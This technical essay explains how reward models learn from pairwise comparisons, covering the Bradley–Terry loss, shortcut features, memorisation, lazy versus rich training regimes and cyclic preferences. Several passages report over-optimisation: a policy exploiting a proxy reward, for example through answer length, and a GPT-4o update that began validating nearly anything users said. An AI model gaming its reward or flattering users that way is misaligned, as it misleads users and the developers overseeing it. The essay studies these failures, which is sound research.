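# Feature Learning and Memorisation in Reward Models: The Effect of Initialisation

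## Reward models and what they can learn from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then use the model in place of human raters when tuning a chatbot, because no team of people could judge every answer the chatbot produces during training.

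A reward model can fit the same recorded choices in several ways. It can learn properties that people care about, such as whether an answer is correct. It can also learn properties that happen to correlate with the choices in one dataset, or memorise the choices individually. In small networks, the initial weights affect how far the network learns new internal features, so initialisation could plausibly influence how a reward model fits the choices.

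### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to imitate answers written by people. It then produces several responses to each prompt, people compare them, and the reward model learns from the comparisons. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the language model (the "policy") so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler substitute for this final stage. It draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

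Training needs a link between two scores and one recorded choice. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual link from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every item a positive strength p, and let item i beat item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Setting p = e^r turns that ratio into a function of the difference between two scores. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the probability of the recorded choice becomes

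σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley–Terry loss on that comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability. It equals log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's.

Before training, a model might give both responses in a comparison the same score. The gap is then 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher after some training, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.127. If it scored 2 points lower instead, the loss would be 2.127. The steepness of the loss falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to about 0.12 at a gap of 2, so a comparison the model already orders correctly affects the weights less than one with a gap near 0. The steepness never reaches zero, so widening an already wide gap always lowers the loss slightly.

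The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. If each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Before comparing their reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted each one so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

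Conventional uses of the Bradley–Terry formula rank players in randomised matches, where a player can face many opponents. Preference data are much sparser. In PRISM, one of the datasets used in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), people judged 3.75 responses on average in the first turn of a conversation and two in each later turn, so each response enters only a few comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the theoretical case for using the formula with such sparse comparisons as underexplored. Learning a separate strength for each response would also provide no score for responses that nobody has compared yet. The network therefore has to compute scores from properties that responses share, and the scores depend on which properties it uses.

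Developers usually start with a trained language model and attach a reward head, a new linear layer that turns the model's last hidden state (its internal activations at the final token) into a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, adds such a layer to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Developers most often go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting. When Gao and colleagues checked this, making four passes instead of one did not change the quality of the responses that the reward model later selected, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

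### Three rules that fit the same labels

Suppose people ask an assistant factual questions, and raters always prefer the correct answer. The training set has four comparisons, and in each one the correct answer also happens to be longer: 60 words against 25, 45 against 20, 80 against 28, and 35 against 15. Here are three scoring rules a reward model might learn from these comparisons.

One rule gives 2 points to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Correctness is a preference feature here, meaning a property that drives the preferences and so carries over to new comparisons. Another rule gives 2 points to any response of more than 30 words and 0 to anything shorter. Length is then a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the labels in this dataset without driving the preferences. A third rule gives 2 points to the four exact texts that the raters preferred and 0 to every other text.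 This is memorisation, which means fitting a comparison using information specific to it, so that the fit is lost when the comparison is left out of training.

All three rules produce a gap of 2 on all four training comparisons, so each has a training accuracy of 100 per cent and a loss of 0.127. Because the gaps are identical, no statistic computed from them alone can distinguish the rules, but new comparisons can. The table gives each rule's accuracy and average loss on the training set, on comparisons set aside at random from the same collection, and on a collection in which the correct answer is short (for example, 12 words) and the wrong one is 70 words long.

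| Scoring rule | Training set | Random test split | Short correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 100%, 0.127 | 100%, 0.127 | 100%, 0.127 |
| Length | 100%, 0.127 | 100%, 0.127 | 0%, 2.127 |
| Stored texts | 100%, 0.127 | 50%, 0.693 | 50%, 0.693 |

A random split reveals when a model has only stored the training texts, because the model scores every unseen response 0 and does no better than chance. It doesn't reveal when a model relies on length, because correct answers also happen to be longer in the test comparisons. On comparisons where correct answers are shorter, the length rule does worse than chance.

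In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sorted decision rules by which tests they pass. They trained a small fully connected network on images in which stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape would also have fitted the training images, and so would the number of white pixels, as the moons were smaller. Since all three rules fitted the data, something about the network determined which one it learned. The design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from learning the location rule. Architecture therefore influences which rule a network learns, and initialisation may too.

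Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of a training example as the probability that the model gives its recorded label after training on the full set, minus the same probability after training without that example. Averaged over the training set, memorisation equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy on a random split. In the invented example, each comparison has a memorisation value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the stored-text rule, and accuracy drops by 50 points. Under the length rule, both numbers are zero. Verhoeven and colleagues extended the idea to preference data as counterfactual memorisation.

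The training and test sets must not share responses. If a rater ranks four responses to one prompt, the ranking yields six comparisons, and splitting those at random puts the same response in both sets. A lookup table that stores a score for each training response would then get some of the test comparisons right. Verhoeven and colleagues split their data by user for a related reason, to keep one person's preferences from appearing in both sets.

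Real reward models also combine these rules. If the shorter answer is correct in a fifth training comparison, the length rule gets it wrong, but a network can correct the error by memorising that case. Training accuracy returns to 100 per cent, and accuracy on the random test falls only by the frequency of such exceptions. It is also not always obvious whether a property is a genuine reason for people's preference or only a surface cue. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his textbook, notes that average users on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, prefer longer and more complete responses. Some of the preference for length is presumably genuine. A better question is whether people's preference would change if the length changed but the content did not. *DynaCF* (2026) trains with roughly this kind of edit, changing surface cues in a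 response while keeping its main content.

### Memorisation and over-optimisation

A reward model that has memorised nothing can still cause over-optimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the quality that the score was meant to track stops improving or falls. For example, a policy optimised against the length rule above will learn to write more than 30 words, whether or not its answers are correct.

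To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They held out 10 per cent for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy (a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved), and α and β are fitted constants. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β).

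*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overfitting, which shows up as a difference between two samples of the same task, from over-optimisation, in which the task itself is slightly wrong. The reward model can look fine on validation comparisons because these contain the sort of responses it trained on, but the policy then moves towards responses of another sort. Lambert gives the example of an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot model, that used a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks had looked good, but the model began to validate nearly anything users told it. OpenAI shipped the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it on 28 April.

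Too little data is a cause of both failures. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that, with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The paper varies M from 600 to 300,000. Over that range √log M grows by only about 40 per cent, so extra data improves safety slowly.

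Their derivation treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so the comparisons carry no information about a response that appears in none of them. In effect, it describes a learner that can only look up responses it has seen. The actual proxies had to score responses to 128 prompts absent from training, so they had to generalise through features of some kind. The law's good fit therefore does not show whether those were preference features or shortcuts.

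### When storing a comparison helps

Feldman argued that memorisation is often part of the best learning strategy, because data about the world have a long tail. Many kinds of case are so rare that a training set of n examples contains just one of each. Storing that example improves predictions on later cases of the same kind, which helps if the kind makes up about 1/n of all cases but gains almost nothing if it is far rarer. A learner cannot tell from one example how rare the kind is, so the best strategy is to store every such example. Feldman gives a numerical illustration with 50,000 samples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies fall off as 1/rank. About 17 per cent of the samples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best achievable.

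For a reward model, the lone example might be a comparison of two replies to a question about an obscure tax rule. No other comparison is relevant to it, so the rater's preference is the best available guess for the next such question. But storing a mislabelled comparison about an ordinary request can only make the model's predictions worse, because plenty of similar comparisons show the right label.

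Feldman's argument may apply less strongly to preference data. He wrote about classification, where most benchmark datasets have few wrong labels, and in his model fitting a lone example helps less when its label is less likely to be right. Preference labels can be far noisier. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6 per cent differed from the noiseless labels. That noise was simulated, but at a similar rate a memorised label would be a much less reliable guide than in Feldman's standard case.

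Storing an example helps only if the network treats the next case of its kind as similar. This similarity depends on the network's internal features, so the same stored comparison could help one network but not another.

### Two meanings of initialisation

Those internal features depend partly on initialisation, a term with two meanings. In theoretical work it usually means the scale of the random weights before training. A large overall scale tends to leave internal features almost unchanged (the lazy regime), while a small one lets them adapt to the task (the rich regime). *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that the relative scale of the layers also matters, and *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) explains that the learning rate does too.

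In work on language models, "initialisation" more often means the pretrained checkpoint, the weights produced by earlier training on text. A checkpoint already has features, and some of them encode values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and quantity of the preference data.

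Both senses of initialisation apply to a typical reward model. Its body starts from a pretrained checkpoint and inherits that checkpoint's weight scale, while its reward head starts from random values whose scale the developer can choose. No published study appears to have tested the effect of weight scale directly, by varying it at initialisation in a language-model reward model and measuring what the model then memorised.

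## How the initial weight scale decides whether features change

The initial weight scale influences whether training is lazy or rich because it sets how far the weights must move, relative to their starting size, for a network to fit its labels. Large weights need to change by only a tiny fraction of their size, while small ones must grow many times over. This explanation is exact for a few simple networks trained on squared loss, but it needs modifying for networks whose layers start at different weight scales, for wide networks, and for the logistic loss that reward models use.

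### Treating the network as a linear model

Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x, and w₀ for its weights before training. While w stays close to w₀, the output is approximately

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) has one entry per weight, giving how fast the output on x rises as that weight increases. The approximation is linear in w, so it amounts to a linear regression in which the entries of the gradient are the features of x and the changes in the weights are the coefficients. The features may be complicated functions of x, but they depend on the weights only through their starting values, so training can't change them.

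The tangent kernel is the similarity between two inputs under these features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

The kernel K determines how learning spreads from one input to another. With squared loss and very small training steps, the output on any input x changes at a rate equal to the sum, over the training examples, of K(x, xᵢ) times the remaining error on example i. If the kernel between two inputs is zero, fitting one has no effect on the other.

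A reward model fits the gap between two responses' scores, so the features of a comparison are the gradient for the preferred response minus the gradient for the rejected one. The kernel between two comparisons is the inner product of their features. When the kernel is large and positive, fitting one comparison also widens the gap in the other. The model can memorise a single comparison when the kernel is near zero, because fitting it leaves the other unchanged.

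Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). In the lazy regime, this kernel stays close to its starting value throughout training, and the network learns the same function as a kernel method, which uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In the rich regime, the kernel changes during training, so the network learns which inputs to treat as similar as well as what to output for them.

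### Why a large output scale makes training lazy

Any smooth network behaves like its linear approximation for the first few steps of training. The approximation can still hold after the loss has fallen a long way, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced this to the scale of the output.

Suppose we multiply a network's output by a constant α. Each weight now has α times as much effect, so the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to bring the output to its target. The gradient changes in proportion to how far the weights move, so its relative change also shrinks as 1/α. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues reduce the argument to one ratio:

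κ = (distance from the starting output to the target) × (curvature) / (slope)².

Here the slope is the size of the output's first derivative with respect to the weights, and the curvature is the size of its second derivative. Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1, although it can also be lazy at larger values. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so κ falls as 1/α, as long as the starting output doesn't also grow.

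They also proved a result for general smooth losses and any fixed training time, provided the network's starting output is zero. As α grows, the weights move by order 1/α and differ from the linearised model's weights by order 1/α². The two models' outputs differ by order 1/α.

In many networks, larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger output multiplier α, as long as the starting output stays bounded. For example, ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so doubling every weight in a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms multiplies its output by 2 to the power q.

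### A network with two weights

The smallest example has a single input fixed at 1 and two layers with one weight each, so f = a × w. Both weights start at s. We subtract the starting output s² and train with squared loss towards a target of 1. The gradient of f is (w, a), so the tangent kernel is a² + w². The weights receive equal updates, so they stay equal, and training ends when a² − s² = 1. The kernel therefore rises from 2s² to 2s² + 2, and κ is 1/(2s²).

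| Starting weight s | Final weight | Kernel before | Kernel after | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.05 | 200 | 202 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 50 |

All three networks reach zero loss. With s = 10, each weight grows by half a per cent and the kernel by 1 per cent. With s = 0.1, the weights grow tenfold and the kernel about a hundredfold.

The learning curves also differ. With s = 10, the error decays exponentially from the start. With s = 0.1, the output barely moves at first, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are small. The output then climbs quickly and levels off, giving an S-shaped curve. Solving the training equation gives a halfway point at time 2.29 for s = 0.1 and 0.0035 for s = 10, about 660 times sooner. If both weights started at exactly zero, neither would ever move, so training from an extremely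 small initial scale takes a very long time.

Without subtracting the starting output, the network with s = 10 begins with an output of 100 and has to come down to 1. Both weights then shrink from 10 to 1, the kernel falls from 200 to 2, and κ is about 0.5 instead of 0.005. For large weights to make training lazy, the output also has to start near the range of its targets. In a reward model, a new head with large random weights would give responses large random scores, and training would have to undo the gaps between those scores before it could fit the labels.

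The kernel can change only in size when there is a single input, but with several inputs it can grow more along some inputs than others. The initial scale then affects which solution the network reaches.

### Which of many perfect fits the network reaches

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the effect of the initial weight scale exactly for diagonal linear networks, where each input xᵢ has its own weights and is combined with the others only at the output. With two layers, the output is the sum of cᵢxᵢ, where cᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value s, the initial scale, so every coefficient starts at zero whatever s is. When there are fewer training examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the labels perfectly.

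If training with very small steps on squared loss reaches zero error, the theorem shows that it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest total of q(cᵢ/s²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

When s is large, z is close to zero and q(z) is roughly z²/4. The network then finds the perfect fit with the least L2 norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. When s is very small, z is large and q(z) grows almost in proportion to |z|. The network then finds the fit with the least L1 norm, the smallest sum of absolute values.

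The gradient on uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, and the same holds for vᵢ with the opposite sign. During training, uᵢ becomes s·e^(Gᵢ) and vᵢ becomes s·e^(−Gᵢ), where s is the initial weight scale and Gᵢ is a running total of how strongly input i has correlated with the remaining error. The coefficient on input i is then 2s² sinh(2Gᵢ). If s is large, tiny values of G are enough to fit the labels. In that range sinh is nearly linear, so every useful input gets a coefficient in proportion to its correlation. If s is small, G has to become large, where sinh is nearly exponential, so an input with a modestly larger G gets a far larger coefficient.

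If the only training example has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and a label of 2, any coefficients with 2c₁ + c₂ = 2 fit it. For each of four scales, the table gives the fit that the theorem predicts and the factor by which the tangent kernel weights each input before and after training.

| Starting weight s | c₁ | c₂ | Kernel weight before (both inputs) | After, x₁ | After, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
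| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 3.8 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 4.0 | 0.04 |

At s = 10 the kernel gives the two inputs equal weight throughout training. At s = 0.01 it comes to weight x₁ a hundred times as heavily as x₂, so two new examples count as similar mainly when their values of x₁ agree. This is the simplest form of feature learning, in which a linear network learns which inputs to use even though it can't build new functions of them.

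The least-L1 fit is sparse because each coefficient adds to the L1 norm in proportion to its size. Raising the prediction by 1 takes half a unit of c₁ or a whole unit of c₂, so the fit with the smallest L1 norm uses x₁ alone. The L1 norm is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4). With the sum of squares, each further increase in c₁ adds more than the last, so using both inputs gives a smaller total. The sum is 0.8 for (0.8, 0.4) and 1 for (1, 0). In general, some least-L1 fit always has no more non-zero coefficients than there are training examples.

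Sparsity can greatly reduce the data a network needs. Woodworth and colleagues consider labels that depend on r out of d random inputs, plus a little noise. To predict new cases well, the least-L1 fit needs on the order of r log d examples, while the least-L2 fit needs on the order of d. With r = 5 and d = 1,000, that is about 35 examples against 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Given only 35 examples, the lazy network would still fit every training label, but it would spread the fit over all 1,000 inputs and predict new cases badly.

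But a sparse fit isn't necessarily the right one. If x₁ in the example above measured length and x₂ measured correctness, a small initial scale would lead the network to rely on length alone. The preference for few features helps when the labels depend on few features and those features can be distinguished from their correlates in the data.

Woodworth and colleagues showed that moderately large starting weights are enough to approximate the least-L2 fit, while some problems need exponentially small ones to approximate the least-L1 fit. If the inputs in the example were 1.1 and 1, with a label of 1.1, c₂ would fall only as about s^0.18, and bringing it down to 0.01 would take a starting weight near 10⁻¹¹. With a third layer, the weights need to be only polynomially small. With slightly more examples than the least-L1 fit needs, the model predicts well even at a much larger s.

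The theorem also covers starting weights that differ between inputs. In the lazy regime, these differences affect the fit. Doubling the starting weights on x₂ moves the large-scale fit from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.5, 1.0). As s approaches zero, the differences stop affecting the fit, which again tends to (1, 0). The theorem covers only diagonal linear networks, but by analogy, a lazily trained reward model would keep the emphasis that its pretrained checkpoint places on each feature, while richer training could override it.

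### When layers start at different sizes

A single number for the initial scale can mislead, as the two-weight network shows. Starting at a = 10 and w = 0.001 gives the same initial output, 0.01, as starting at a = w = 0.1, and the target is again 1 above it. But the kernel grows only from 100 to 100.02, whereas it grew a hundredfold from a = w = 0.1. The two starts differ in a² − w², which very small training steps keep constant and on which *Get rich quick* builds its analysis.

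With several inputs, w becomes a vector and the network computes a(w · x). Its tangent kernel is

a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′).

If a starts much larger than w, the first term dominates and barely changes, because nearly all the movement is in w. The vector w turns to fit the task while the kernel stays nearly fixed, so training is lazy. If w starts much larger than a, the second term dominates, and the network can respond only along the direction of w. Training quickly adjusts a to find the best fit in that direction, then very slowly rotates w towards the direction that fits the task. The kernel changes only after a long delay, which grows with the imbalance. If both start small and equal, w rotates towards the task direction while the output is still near zero, and then both weights grow.

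Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended such exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with many hidden units and outputs. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the starting layers differ by a uniform amount, λ. When λ is near zero, each component of the task follows an S-shaped curve, and the network learns the strongest components first. When λ is large, whether positive or negative, every component follows the same exponential curve, at a rate set by λ.

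With λ = 0, the final representations reflect the structure of the task at any overall scale. In the two-weight network at s = 10, by contrast, training was lazy although the layers were balanced. The results differ because Dominé and colleagues don't subtract the starting output, so their large balanced network corresponds to the case in which the kernel fell from 200 to 2.

They also found that, because of this imbalance, task-specific features form in a layer that starts small, while a layer that starts large stays generic. In their fine-tuning simulations, the trained network converged faster and performed better on new data after they rescaled it to make its second layer larger than its first.

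*Get rich quick* shows that in two-layer ReLU networks with a small overall scale, making the last layer larger than the first speeds up feature learning, whereas in linear networks it makes learning lazy. Each ReLU unit is active only for inputs on one side of a boundary, and the direction of its incoming weights sets that boundary. Small incoming weights feeding a large outgoing weight can change direction very quickly. Many units then switch on or off for many inputs, which changes the kernel even though the weights have moved little in absolute terms.

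The reward head is the last layer of a reward model, and the gradient that reaches the rest of the network is proportional to the head's weights. Larger initial weights in the head would therefore make the rest of the network learn faster relative to the head. The linear results suggest that this would make training lazier, but the ReLU results suggest the opposite. Neither analysis covers a transformer that starts from pretrained weights, so it is unclear from theory alone which effect a reward model would show.

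### Width, learning rate and parameterisation

Adding units can have the same effect as enlarging the weights. If we add the outputs of k copies of the two-weight network, subtract the starting total and train towards a target of 1, each pair has to contribute only 1/k, and the kernel goes from 2ks² to 2ks² + 2. With 10,000 pairs and s = 0.1, it goes from 200 to 202, as it did for one pair with s = 10.

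Realistic starting weights don't need the subtraction because their signs are random, so their contributions to the output largely cancel. The output therefore grows only as √k, while the kernel, which sums squares, grows as k. Woodworth and colleagues found that, for a class of matrix models, the regime depends on the starting output multiplied by √k. A wide enough model can therefore train lazily even if its starting output is close to zero. The infinite-width theorem of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler is the limiting case. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states the theorem as follows: the kernel of a fully connected network converges to a fixed kernel as all the layers widen, for any training time up to a set bound.

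A wide network doesn't have to be lazy, however, if the developer adjusts the other settings to match its width. Karkada's tutorial derives the available choices for a three-layer linear network with n units per hidden layer. The activations in a hidden layer form a vector of length about √n. If every layer must contribute to learning and outputs must change at a rate that doesn't depend on width, only one choice remains. Each training step changes the hidden vector by an amount of size n^r, and the developer can choose any r from 0 to 1/2.

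At r = 0, the relative change in the hidden vector is about 1/√n. Up to constant factors, that is 1/64 for a width of 4,096 and 1/128 for a width of 16,384, so wider networks are lazier. At r = 1/2 (the maximal update parameterisation, or μP), the relative change doesn't shrink with width. For any r below 1/2, the network becomes lazy as width goes to infinity. The starting output scales as n^(−r), so a wide network that learns features must start with outputs close to zero.

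Developers can reach the same r by shrinking the starting weights and raising fixed multipliers on each layer, or by taking the r = 0 network, dividing its output by γ = n^r and multiplying its learning rate by γ². Both methods produce the same training path, so the initial weight scale is hard to interpret without the learning rates and multipliers. An experimenter who widens the network but holds γ fixed also makes training lazier without intending to.

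By default, most software shrinks the starting weights with width but uses one learning rate for every layer, which puts it outside this scale. In a wide enough network, the outputs then diverge. When Karkada trained a convolutional image classifier this way, the instability appeared at practical widths only after he raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 1. Ordinary networks of moderate width may therefore train much like μP networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) likewise say that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit in their review for physicists, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*.

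### Why the logistic loss is different

With squared loss, the weights stop moving once the network's outputs reach their finite targets. Logistic loss has no finite target, so when a network can fit the labels perfectly, its weights keep growing, and a network that starts in the lazy regime must leave it if training goes on long enough.

Suppose the gap g in a comparison is the two-weight network's output minus its starting value. The kernel is then 2s² + 2g, which is double its starting value when g = s². With an initial weight scale of s = 0.1, the kernel doubles at a gap of 0.01, where the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.688, barely below its starting value of 0.693. With s = 1, it doubles at a gap of 1, where the loss is 0.313. With s = 10, it doubles at a gap of 100, where the loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

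*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for diagonal linear networks with D layers. It assumes data that the network can classify perfectly and uses the exponential loss, e^(−gap), which behaves like the logistic loss once gaps are large. Because the coefficients grow without limit, the theorems compare their direction with the direction of the smallest coefficients that give every example a gap of at least 1.

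The solution a network reaches depends on how log(1/loss) compares with s^D. While log(1/loss) is much smaller than s^D, a network with a large initial scale follows the lazy path towards the least-L2 solution. It leaves that path when the two become comparable. When log(1/loss) is much larger, the network reaches the least-L1 solution if the same examples still have the smallest gaps late in training. If those examples change, the path is harder to predict, and networks with three or more layers can end at a different sparse solution.

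Moroshko and colleagues simulated two-layer networks on three data points to see what losses this would take. With s = 100, a network had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ before it moved visibly away from the least-L2 solution. Double-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴. Even with s = 1, a network had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to come close to the least-L1 solution. At moderate scales and realistic losses, the networks reached solutions that matched neither of these. Smaller starting weights and extra layers both made the sparse, least-L1 solution easier to reach.

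### What this implies for one epoch of reward modelling

A reward model's loss stays far above such losses, partly because its labels are noisy. If raters pick the better response 75 per cent of the time on every comparison, the lowest average loss a model can achieve on new comparisons is 0.562, at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Wider gaps would raise the loss, because the model would be overconfident on the quarter of comparisons with the opposite label.

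During a single epoch, the model is scored on each comparison before it trains on it. The running training loss therefore behaves like a loss on new data, and storing individual labels can't push it below that floor. In the two-weight network, a gap of 1.1 raises the kernel from 200 to 202.2 if s = 10 and from 0.02 to 2.22 if s = 0.1. These figures are almost the same as for squared loss with a target of 1. Noisy labels and a single pass in effect give the logistic loss a finite target.

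The eventual escape from the lazy regime therefore matters little for a reward model trained for about one epoch. A model that starts out lazy should still be lazy when training ends, and its initial scale should still affect which features it relies on. If the initial scale is small enough, the model's features can change substantially while the loss is still around 0.6. This is an inference from much simpler networks, and pretrained weights could shift the boundary between the lazy and feature-learning regimes.

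Training on the same noisy labels for many epochs can lead a reward model to memorise them. As the model fits these labels, its reward gaps widen, which moves the kernel further from its starting value. A longer run could therefore show both more memorisation and more feature change without either having caused the other. To isolate the effect of initial scale, an experimenter would need to compare reward models at the same training loss, since models with different initial scales can reach very different losses after the same number of epochs.

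## What a model trained on comparisons can memorise

The lowest training loss a reward model can reach depends on which responses the comparisons share, as well as on its initial weights. Because the model gives each response a single score, it can't fit some sets of labels. For other sets of comparisons, it can fit any labels, even random ones, and the scale of the initial weights then influences whether it does so through shared features or by memorising.

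### Cycles and scalar scores

Suppose raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, all for the same prompt. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that no set of scores can represent a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. A reward model gives each response one score, so the three gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero. The Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of the gap, so its mean over the three comparisons can't be lower than the loss at a gap of zero, which is 0.693. The model reaches that value by giving all three responses the same score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would order two of the comparisons correctly, but the gaps would be 1, 1 and −2, and the mean loss would be 0.918.

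Preferences can be inconsistent with scalar scores even when they contain no such cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a scalar reward can reproduce a set of preference probabilities if and only if their log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. For example, if people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time and B to C 75 per cent of the time, both log odds are 1.10, so a scalar reward requires them to prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time. If they do so only 75 per cent of the time, the sum around the loop is 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.10 = 1.10, and no scores match all three probabilities even though the ranking is still clear.

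*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits the preferences in such cases into a linear part, which a ranking can express, and a cyclic part. In the example, the cyclic part is a third of 1.10, or about 0.37, on each comparison. The linear part is larger on all three comparisons, so the preferences remain transitive.

A reward can meet the condition and still be incorrect, because a scalar score excludes cycles but can still encode shortcuts. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers raters whose limited attention leaves room for default preferences, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. If a default sums to zero around every cycle, as it can, a Bradley–Terry model fits it perfectly as though it were part of the reward.

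Genuine cycles can arise when objects have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons, as the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built cycles this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. For instance, A might be preferred to B for its honesty, and B to C for its helpfulness. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, on four sets of these cycles.

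The Bradley–Terry models reached accuracies of 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. A scalar score can correctly order at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the ceiling is 66.7 per cent. Three of the results are closer to this ceiling than to chance, although Zhang and colleagues compare them to random guessing. Their own model, which gives each response a vector instead of a number, scored 100 per cent on all four sets. In two dimensions, the gap between two responses is the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other, so three vectors of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which every gap is 0.87. The sets contained only 216 to 363 instances and the test pairs came from the training dataset, so the perfect scores mainly show that the model can represent cycles.

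A joint comparator, which reads both responses together and outputs a preference, can also represent cycles. It can learn a separate answer for each pair because its answers need not be differences between scores. However, comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 judgements, while a scalar model needs only ten scores. Zhang and colleagues also note that the order of the two responses affects the result. Developers shuffle the order during training to reduce this effect, but the output remains highly asymmetric.

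### When one score per response offers no protection

The limit on scalar models applies only if the comparisons form cycles. If each response appears in just one comparison, a table of stored scores can fit all the labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. A flexible enough network can do the same, so the scalar form does not prevent a model from memorising noise.

Comparing the same responses repeatedly somewhat limits what a model can memorise. Four responses to one prompt allow six comparisons, which can be labelled in 64 ways. A scalar model could fit all six labels only in the 24 cases that correspond to a ranking. But if one rater produced the labels by ranking the four responses, the labels can't contain a cycle, so the model can fit them even if the ranking was careless.

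*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of a table of scores overfitting a rare comparison. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. That single label is wrong with probability 0.27. Whether or not it is wrong, widening the gap between the first and third scores in the direction of the label always lowers the loss, so the best fit has an infinite gap. If the label is wrong, the third response gets the highest score, and a policy optimised against these scores would choose it.

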